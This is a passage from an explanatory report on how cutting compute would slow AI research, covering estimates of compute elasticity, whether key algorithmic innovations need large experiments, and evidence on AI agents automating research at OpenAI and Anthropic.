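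In the combined data on 136 results, 1 per cent more compute went with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent faster progress. Across the two tests, the figure ranged from 0.11 to 0.25. For researchers' ability, it was between 0.25 and 0.35. Taken literally, the compute figures imply that a team with a fifth of the compute progresses only 1.2 to 1.5 times more slowly. The results changed little when Besiroglu and his co-authors randomly removed up to 5 per cent of the data or grouped the papers into longer or shorter periods. They also estimated s and found values close to 1.

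These figures are lower than almost anything in the discussion of today's AI companies, and the comparison has several problems. The paper counts only the compute used to train the published model, leaving out earlier trials and failed ideas. Better-funded teams may also differ from others in ways that the measure of ability misses. Most importantly, the teams could build on each other's published work, so a team with little compute could start from a method that someone else had found with a lot of it. The estimate therefore shows how compute affects one paper in an open field, not what would happen if a whole country had less compute and the leading companies kept their best methods secret.

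The study suggests that compute was already unusually important in AI research. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a team choosing its inputs efficiently would spend 29 to 44 per cent of its budget on computing. In American science and engineering generally, equipment accounts for less than 20 per cent.

### What forecasters expect

Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed, which implies an elasticity of 0.51. A fivefold cut would then slow research by a factor of about 2.3. The estimate is a judgement about an AI company that uses compute for both experiments and automated researchers. It assumes more wasted parallel work than the calculation above, which would put the advantage at about 2.6 times.

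The AI Futures Project expects compute to matter more. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports the project's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, which is an elasticity of 0.70. At that elasticity, a fivefold cut in compute would slow the process by a factor of about 3.1.

Part of the difference is that the AI Futures Project's figure describes the speed of overall AI progress, and a company needs compute to train better models as well as to discover better methods. A simple model shows how the effects combine. Suppose a company's compute for every purpose falls by a factor of c, its research effort falls by c^z, and h measures how quickly further improvements in software get harder to find. If the best model's capability builds up through continuous training, progress to any given level eventually slows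 by a factor of

N = c^((z + h)/(1 + h))

The company with less training compute needs better software to reach the same capability, and that software takes longer to find. If h is zero, improvements never get harder, so progress slows only because research effort falls, and the slowdown N is c^z. If h is very large, better software can hardly make up for the missing training compute, and N approaches c. If compute is cut tenfold (c = 10), with z = 0.4 and h = 1, research effort falls 2.5-fold and progress slows fivefold.

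 These values reproduce the AI Futures Project's figure by design, so they explain how it could arise without providing evidence that it is right.

If training hit a plateau, so that more training compute no longer improved models, smaller runs would do no direct harm, and cutting compute would slow progress only by slowing research. In this example, a tenfold cut would slow progress by a factor of 2.5 instead of five.

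Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate to criticise Plan A, which would pause software progress from about 2030 while the supply of chips kept growing. If the deal broke down in 2033, with 100 times as much compute, the intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster. After another hundredfold increase by 2040, it would run about 600 times faster, so what would once have taken a year might take a day. This assumes the elasticity stays the same over a 10,000-fold range, far beyond anything researchers have measured. The assumption is much more plausible for a fivefold cut in compute.

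| Source | Basis | Slowdown from a fivefold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Measured in vision papers, 2012–2021 | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | Estimated from company data, with a assumed to be 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | Estimated from company data, with s taken as 0 | 5 times |
| Parrack | Judgement | 2.3 times |
| AI Futures Project | Judgement, for overall AI progress | 3.1 times |

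The judgements agree more closely with each other than the measurements do, but that doesn't make them more reliable. A reasonable working assumption is that a fivefold cut in compute slows research by a factor of two to three, though the measurements don't rule out a much smaller or larger effect.

### From slower research to a lag

Policymakers usually want to know how many months behind a rival would be if its compute were cut. The answer depends on whether research input keeps growing for reasons outside AI progress or because of it.

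Take steady growth first. Suppose that a company's capability depends on all the research it has done so far, and that research input grows at a continuous rate g. A rival always has 1/k of the leader's input, so its accumulated research is also 1/k of the leader's. It reaches the leader's current total after

lag = ln k / g

If k is 1.9, as in Parrack's estimate, and research input triples every year, so that g is ln 3, or 1.10, the lag is 0.64/1.10 = 0.58 years, or about seven months. It stays at that level for as long as the handicap lasts. If the two companies start equal and the handicap begins today, the lag reaches four months after one year and six months after two.

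k and g must describe the same thing. Research input here means people, agents and compute combined. If compute alone tripled each year and research speed grew with its square root, research speed would rise 1.7-fold a year, and the lag would be 14 months. The formula also assumes that the rival discovers everything itself. Parrack puts America's research lead at only a few months, and copying is one possible reason it is shorter than these figures.

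Export controls may slow the growth of a rival's compute rather than hold it at a constant fraction of the leader's, in which case the rival keeps falling further behind. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* concludes that if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can complete will also grow half as fast. At that rate, a rival that started level with the leader would be one year behind after two years and two years behind after four.

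When automation is self-reinforcing on a fixed stock of chips, however, a rival whose research is slower by the same factor k at every level of software takes k times as long to reach any given level, as with countries A and B in the earlier example. If k is 1.9, the rival needs 23 months to do what the leader does in 12.

This calculation assumes that both start with the same software, neither gets more chips and neither copies the other. It also assumes that k stays constant, although k would probably rise as agents took over from human researchers, because the shortage would then affect both inputs.

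The rule for steady growth probably fits the present better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. It roughly estimates the actual figure since coding agents appeared at 9 per cent and rising. In a later note (METR 2026), two of the paper's authors describe the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

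Tadepalli is similarly unsure. AI progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. Uncertainty about s accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in this outcome, compared with 45 per cent for uncertainty about how quickly AI becomes more efficient. But s has so little influence partly because the model leaves out experiments, where disagreement about substitution is greatest.

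Larsen and Dean estimate a one-year delay in the self-reinforcing case, assuming a growing supply of chips. Their cap covers experiments, data generation, training more capable models and the agents that help with any of these. Going from 64 to 15 per cent of a company's compute would be a 4.3-fold cut, but if the company's total compute quadrupled every year, its research compute would return to its old level after about a year. This gives roughly the same delay without a detailed model of an intelligence explosion. The delay would be longer if chip supplies grew more slowly, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

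## Whether important discoveries need large experiments

A chip shortage also slows research more if useful experiments have to be large. Whitfill and Wu's data implied a modest slowdown if all research compute counts, but a fivefold slowdown if only experiments near the size of a company's largest models count. If researchers can find and confirm the best ideas on a few chips, a rival can keep making discoveries with whatever hardware it has.

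### What published innovations cost to develop

The main evidence for the few-chips view comes from Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. Barnett also estimated the combined speed of the chips used for each innovation, because some methods need many chips for only a short time.

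Here are some examples. The last column assumes that an H100 performs 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, as in the earlier sections.

| Innovation | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Days on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the basic design of today's language models | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 1 |
| FlashAttention, which uses a GPU's memory more efficiently | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 18 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3,000 |
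| DeepSeekMoE, which uses only part of the model for each token | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3,400 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 11,000 |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under strict limits on compute or hardware. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in about a week. About half would also have been possible with only eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough hardware already. Even multi-token prediction, the most compute-intensive innovation on the list, would take 1,000 H100s only 11 days.

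However, among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Falling prices explain only a small part of this growth, since a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing performance each year. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. None of the eight innovations from 2024 would have fit under the GPT-2 limit. But researchers with more hardware also tend to use more compute, so some of these projects might have succeeded with less.

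Counting innovations also gives them all equal weight, so the transformer counts for as much as a small improvement in how a model splits text into tokens. Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP, mostly because they perform the same calculations more efficiently, yet researchers tested one of them on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. Barnett had no hardware figures for 13 innovations, including six of the seven that took more than 10^23 FLOP, so the result for eight H100s is weak evidence about those that took the most compute.

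The study's most serious omission is failed attempts, which researchers seldom publish. If one idea in 50 works and testing a bad idea takes as much compute as testing a good one, an innovation whose own experiments used 10^24 FLOP would require 5 × 10^25 FLOP once failures are counted, enough to keep 1,000 H100s busy for almost four years. Researchers can usually abandon bad ideas early, so the true multiple is probably below 50, but nobody outside the companies knows the figure. The study also leaves out post-training, the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and later experiments that confirmed an innovation in larger models.

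A limit on the size of each project is also different from export controls, which reduce the total number of chips. A country that lost half its chips could still carry out every project on Barnett's list, but it could run only half as many at once. The study therefore suggests that chip shortages rarely make a particular discovery impossible, but it doesn't show how much they slow discovery.

### Innovations that pay off in large runs

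The opposing view is that the most valuable innovations need scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separated methods that help at every size from methods whose benefit appears mainly in large training runs. They measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, which is the same ratio as the compute efficiency in Reflection AI's tests. From published results, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeekMoE, and classified both as scale-dependent. Two methods that help at any size, layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings, had gains of only about 1.7 each. (Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and rotary embeddings tell the model where each token stands in the text.)

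The researchers, from the University of Chicago, then trained small versions of GPT-2 with 50 million and 110 million parameters. They tested two supposedly scale-dependent methods, multi-query attention and sparse attention, which reduce the memory or computation a model needs to relate tokens to one another.

| Change | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
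| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | 3.5 | 1.8 |

A gain below 1 means that the method wastes compute. Both scale-dependent methods wasted compute in the smaller model and had a gain of about 1 in the larger one, while the methods that were supposed to help at any size lost part of their advantage. Sanderson and colleagues infer that hardware controls can't stop algorithmic progress but may slow the kind that brings the largest gains. One of the colleagues, Josephson (2025), went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary for Epoch AI's newsletter, writing that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that scale-dependent methods had produced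 perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain.

These experiments only weakly support that claim, because the two models differ only about twofold in size and neither scale-dependent method showed a clear benefit. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

Multi-query attention is also a poor test case because it is meant to make a finished model run more efficiently, and the experiments measured only training. Its inventor reported in 2019 that it made a small model generate text about 12 times faster. Researchers could have worked out by calculation alone that it would help large models more, since it shrinks the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory.

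The history of the transformer also counts against Josephson's claim. The estimated gain of at least 20-fold comes from the original paper, in which a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP matched a translation system trained with 7.7 × 10^19. An H100 could now train that transformer in a little over two hours. Mixture-of-experts language models and multi-query attention also seem to have come from experiments of roughly 10^19 FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers may often discover scale-dependent methods in small experiments. Their labels describe the scale at which a method helps most, which can be very different from the scale at which researchers first notice it.

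### How much progress came from larger runs

A study from MIT provides stronger evidence that scale matters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began by changing the features of a small transformer one at a time, and found that most modern features saved less than half of the compute. Replacing four of them with older versions at once made training only 1.33 times less efficient, although multiplying their separate effects predicted 3.55 times.

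They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, a leading design for language before 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient in small runs and 29 times in somewhat larger ones. The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023, and arrived at this breakdown:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
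|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times |
| From an older rule for balancing parameters and data to the Chinchilla law | 3.7 times |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The transformer and the Chinchilla law account for 88 per cent of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Both are scale-dependent, so their benefit grows with the size of the training run. At 10^16 FLOP, the same period's innovations might make training only about 20 times as efficient. So part of the progress that looked like a steady stream of new ideas came from companies applying two old ones to larger runs.

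The exact figures are very uncertain. The largest experiments used about 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, at least 10,000 times less than the models the estimate describes. Epoch AI called an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. If the difference in slope between the transformer and the LSTM were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make it harder both to discover efficient methods and to benefit from them. Yet their final experiments took only three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. If the transformer's growing advantage is visible on such a small system, researchers don't always need a large experiment to discover a method whose advantage grows with scale.

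### When a small experiment picks the wrong method

The difficulty arises when the better method for a large run is the worse one in a small test. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show how this can happen:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(-0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(-0.093)

The transformer's loss falls faster but starts from a higher level. The curves cross where

C = (86.2/39.7)^(1/0.026) ≈ 9 × 10^12 FLOP

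This is far below the range of the experiments, and an H100 performs that many operations in a small fraction of a second. The transformer would therefore have performed better in any realistic test.

But researchers usually compare a rough version of a new idea with a baseline that others have tuned for years. Suppose that the first transformer had been so badly tuned that it needed ten times as much compute to reach any given loss. The crossing would then move up to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP:

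| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss of the LSTM | Loss of the badly tuned transformer | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.82 | 6.20 | LSTM |
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 5.37 | LSTM |
| 10^17 | 4.78 | 4.70 | Transformer |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 4.16 | Transformer |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.86 | Transformer |

A researcher limited to 10^16 FLOP would reject the badly tuned transformer, yet it could match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP using about 1/34 of the compute. If poor tuning makes the transformer need ten times as much compute, the point at which it overtakes the LSTM rises almost 4,000-fold, because the two scaling curves have such similar slopes.

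Comparing two sizes would reveal the mistake. Between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP, the transformer's loss falls by 0.83 and the LSTM's by 0.56, so a researcher who extended both trends would expect the transformer to soon overtake the LSTM. Companies test ideas at several sizes partly for this reason. But a company with hundreds of ideas and few chips may drop most of them after a single small run.

More compute makes such mistakes less likely. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that even a terrible version of the transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Researchers who can run large experiments therefore need less judgement to recognise a good idea.

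The ranking of real methods does sometimes reverse as experiments get larger, and the clearest examples come from filtering training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared raw web text with five filtered versions of it. Raw text gave the worst results with little compute, but it beat all five filtered versions with enough compute and models of at least 330 million parameters. With a model of 15 million parameters, raw text seemed unlikely to catch up with four of the filtered versions however long the training, so a researcher who tested only models of that size would not have discovered the reversal.

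Mohri and colleagues predict that, for a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, training on raw text could overtake training on text from a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is hundreds of times more compute than observers expect the largest runs to use in 2027, so filtering remains worthwhile for now. But the best filter changes at much smaller amounts of compute. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of one web collection to keep rises in proportion to C^0.14, where C is training compute, from roughly the top 4 per cent at 10^20 FLOP to the top 10 per cent at 10^23. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar pattern in models trained on images and text. Strict filtering worked best in short training runs, but its advantage faded as the models saw the same examples repeatedly.

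Methods for reinforcement learning can cross too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a model's improvement with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, S is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose S is 0.2 and B is 1 for two methods. The quick method has a ceiling of 0.5 and an M of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow method has a ceiling of 0.6 and an M of 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the quick method leads by 0.35 to 0.30. The curves cross at 5,000 GPU-hours, and after 100,000 GPU-hours the slow method leads by 0.59 to 0.50.

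Khatri and colleagues found that some methods did better than others with little compute but worse with more. They could often predict this from the early part of a run. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 GPUs for about 17 days.

Predicting much further ahead may not work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts are highly reliable up to about twice the test run's compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. If that is the limit, a reliable forecast needs a test run half as large as the final one. Reflection AI's reinforcement learning for Beam took about 7 million chip-hours, so the test would need about 3.5 million, 35 times as many as the largest run by Khatri and colleagues. Choosing between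 two methods requires less precision than forecasting a score, but the case for large experiments is still strongest in reinforcement learning.

### If training runs stop growing

The part of algorithmic progress that came from larger runs would disappear once runs stopped growing. Davidson expects this loss to be small and illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so training seems to have become 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could apply the 2026 methods to a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, training has become 2.5 times as efficient at constant compute.

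The curves for the LSTM and the transformer suggest that Davidson's example is realistic. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is compute. Tripling the compute raises the gain by 36 per cent, close to the 33 per cent in the example, whereas a thousandfold increase raises it about sevenfold. The distortion is large mainly when researchers compare new models with very old ones. In an extreme case from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to the LSTM, but no more efficient relative to ordinary transformers.

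Still, a modest correction can change the conclusion. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.5-fold gain is 24 per cent less progress than a 3.3-fold one. If r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles, seemed to be 1.2, the corrected value would be about 0.9. Automated research on a fixed stock of chips would then slow down instead of accelerating.

Forethought thinks scale-dependence could also make future progress faster than past trends suggest, because larger runs may make previously worthless methods useful. It cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models that found gains of 7x and 20x, both increasing with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2x. If those studies are right, scale-dependent methods account for even more of past progress. A cap on the size of training runs would then hold back capabilities for longer than older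 estimates implied, because fewer algorithmic gains would be available below the cap. Preventing new algorithms while runs kept growing would be harder, because the best ones would become increasingly obvious.

### Better data also takes chips

Much of this evidence concerns model design, but data may matter more. In Patel and Han's experiment, the efficiency gain from better data was about three times as large as the gain from better models. To improve the model, they moved from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. To improve the data, they moved from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection of text that a trained classifier had selected as useful.

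The two kinds of improvement hardly affected each other. Adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so researchers can test new data without also testing every new model design. Even the largest runs, of 10^19 FLOP, would take one H100 only about seven hours each, so a group with few chips could have found these improvements. Patel and Han also cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trial and error. That would take many small runs, and the best data for a small run may be wrong for a large one.

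Producing the data takes chips as well. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a classifier with a billion parameters would need about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to read 240 trillion tokens, or two weeks on 1,000 H100s. Simpler filters need far less compute. Writing synthetic data can take much more chip time. At the 1,000 tokens per chip per second assumed earlier, 10 trillion tokens would take about 116,000 chip-days, or 4 per cent of the chip time for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Li and Bye's estimates imply that a top-tier model needs 11 to 57 times as much hardware, so using one to write the same text would take between 40 per cent and more than twice the chip time of that training run.

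### Finding, checking and profiting

Researchers can often find an idea with very little compute. More chips let them try more ideas, but each attempt can be small. The main exceptions are ideas that work only on a capable model. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reinforce. But a group can start from an open-weight model, so it doesn't always need the chips to train its own.

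Checking whether an idea works in a large run is where chips matter more. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Josephson adds that the experiments leading companies call small may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. The cost of a check depends on how far researchers can trust an extrapolation. Here is the cost of a single test before a run of 10^26 FLOP:

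| Final run compared with the test | Compute for the test (FLOP) | H100s needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times larger | 10^23 | 95 |
| 100 times larger | 10^24 | 950 |
| 15 times larger | 6.7 × 10^24 | 6,300 |
| Twice as large | 5 × 10^25 | 48,000 |

A company with 100,000 H100s could run about 100 such tests at once if the results are good enough to predict a final run 100 times larger than each test, but only two if the final run can be no more than twice as large as the test. Whitfill and Wu's estimate with near-frontier experiments fits the second case much better. Pretraining seems closer to the first, since Reflection AI relied on test models up to about a fifteenth the size of the final run and learned a good deal from smaller ones.

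Chips matter most directly for profiting from an idea. If a method's advantage grows with training compute as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gets about half the leader's efficiency gain. Methods that make inference cheaper are also worth more to a company that runs many copies of its models.

If pretraining plateaued and its runs stopped growing, the checks they require would stop growing too, and a rival whose chip supply kept increasing could run more of them each year. The leader would also stop getting ever larger gains from methods whose benefits depend on scale. But if companies moved the freed chips to reinforcement learning and its runs kept growing, the checks would again need more chips, and a rival short of chips could run fewer of them.

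## How far AI research is automated and what that does to demand for chips

AI agents now choose, code and run some of a company's experiments. If they do this well, a company can turn more chips directly into more research. But agents might also choose experiments so well that the company needs fewer experiments, and therefore fewer chips.

### How much work agents do

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of one agent running) for every human workday. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

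A junior AI researcher earns roughly $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. The median researcher's agents cost about half that per day, while those of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost $7,000, almost six times the researcher's pay. At $2 per H100-hour, $7,000 would rent 146 H100s for a day, but the agents use fewer because customer prices include a profit margin. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top researchers' bills had reached $23,000 a day by November.

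Agents are much better at some of this work than the rest. Without help, they completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference systems. In the six months before OpenAI's September figures, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. So agents running on AI chips already do many hours of research work, but OpenAI can't use unlimited hours of it without more people to direct them.

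### Faster progress at Anthropic

Companies care about better models, and hours of work are only an input to them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the improvement in models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

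The main measurement, by METR, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

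METR is less sure of the cause, but guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

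Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

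Training compute is also only part of a company's compute. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments too. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. If R&D compute stays on its old growth path, research labour, including the work of agents, must be 3.2 times what it would otherwise have been. If compute rises in step with labour, 1.9 times as much of each is enough, and compute accounts for 45 per cent of the speedup. If the 80 per cent that METR attributes to AI includes this extra compute, AI labour directly contributes 0.55 × 80, or 44 per cent. Tadepalli also concludes that AI labour's direct contribution is below half, and sees this as a reason for regulators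 to restrict R&D compute.

Estimates of how much more work researchers get done are too imprecise to show whether to expect a large increase in R&D compute or none. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Other METR staff disagree, and even if Kwa is right, "more than doubled" is consistent with either outcome.

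### Work without clear answers

Most of the evidence from Anthropic concerns tasks that a computer can score. Two weeks later, METR's update on publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress is still exponential on tasks with checkable answers. In METR's original measurements, the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

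The models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its employees found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Forecasters extrapolate METR's trend to estimate the length of tasks the newest models can complete. Naam compared these estimates with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated task length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios are 111 and 114 for the forecast in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario in which AI soon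 automates AI research.

If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap equals 20 months of progress. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because task length in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. But tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents higher-level work as they improve, which could hold down the measured success rate. Naam's argument makes it less likely that chips will soon replace researchers, but it gives no reason to expect human researchers to need less compute for experiments in the meantime.

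### The cost of a one per cent improvement

A fair comparison of agents and people has to count the cost of experiments as well as wages and inference. METR (2026) does this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. On small budgets, agents often achieve more per dollar than people because they quickly find the easy improvements, but they fall behind on larger budgets.

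METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. The contest credits four recent records to AI agents (METR, 2026). METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to calculate that cutting the training time by 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. In total, the contestants' work was worth around $250,000.

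METR then gave agents up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on a record from March 2026. It reran their solutions many times to separate real improvements from luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found none. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. The $3,300 figure falls to $120 if a 1 per cent improvement takes $1,000 of human work, and rises to $14,400 if it takes $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

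Two leading contestants, who set 25 records between them, said they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 in total on GPUs. That is about $240 to $320 per record, compared with about $3,600 for the 24 hours of work each record took, so chips made up less than a tenth of the cost. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." In most of the agents' runs, by contrast, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost, and most of the rest was inference, which also takes chips.

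The agents also seem to have used more GPU time for the same gain. The six human records that METR examined closely were improvements of 1.6 per cent on average, so human contestants probably needed $150 to $200 of GPU time per 1 per cent. At its expenditure horizon, Opus 4.8 had spent $3,300 on an improvement of 1.3 per cent. If 70 to 90 per cent of that went on experiments, it used roughly ten times as much GPU time per 1 per cent as the humans.

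However, METR thinks its setup was wasteful. Each agent had 32 H100s available the whole time, so it had little reason to use them sparingly. The record the agents started from also included improvements by earlier agents, which left fewer easy ones to find. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out the newest models of the time.

The AI company Prime Intellect has since tested some of these models on a related contest about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models. Claude Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap to the target, and Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent. Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days, and about half of its progress came after the first day. So newer models may get more out of each GPU-hour and still benefit from many more hours.

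### Reaching the same result with fewer experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can save experiment compute. It is designed to measure how well AI models choose and interpret experiments, separately from how well they write code. In its eight tasks, which include selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models, the model under test only describes experiments and draws conclusions from the results. Another agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of GPU time.

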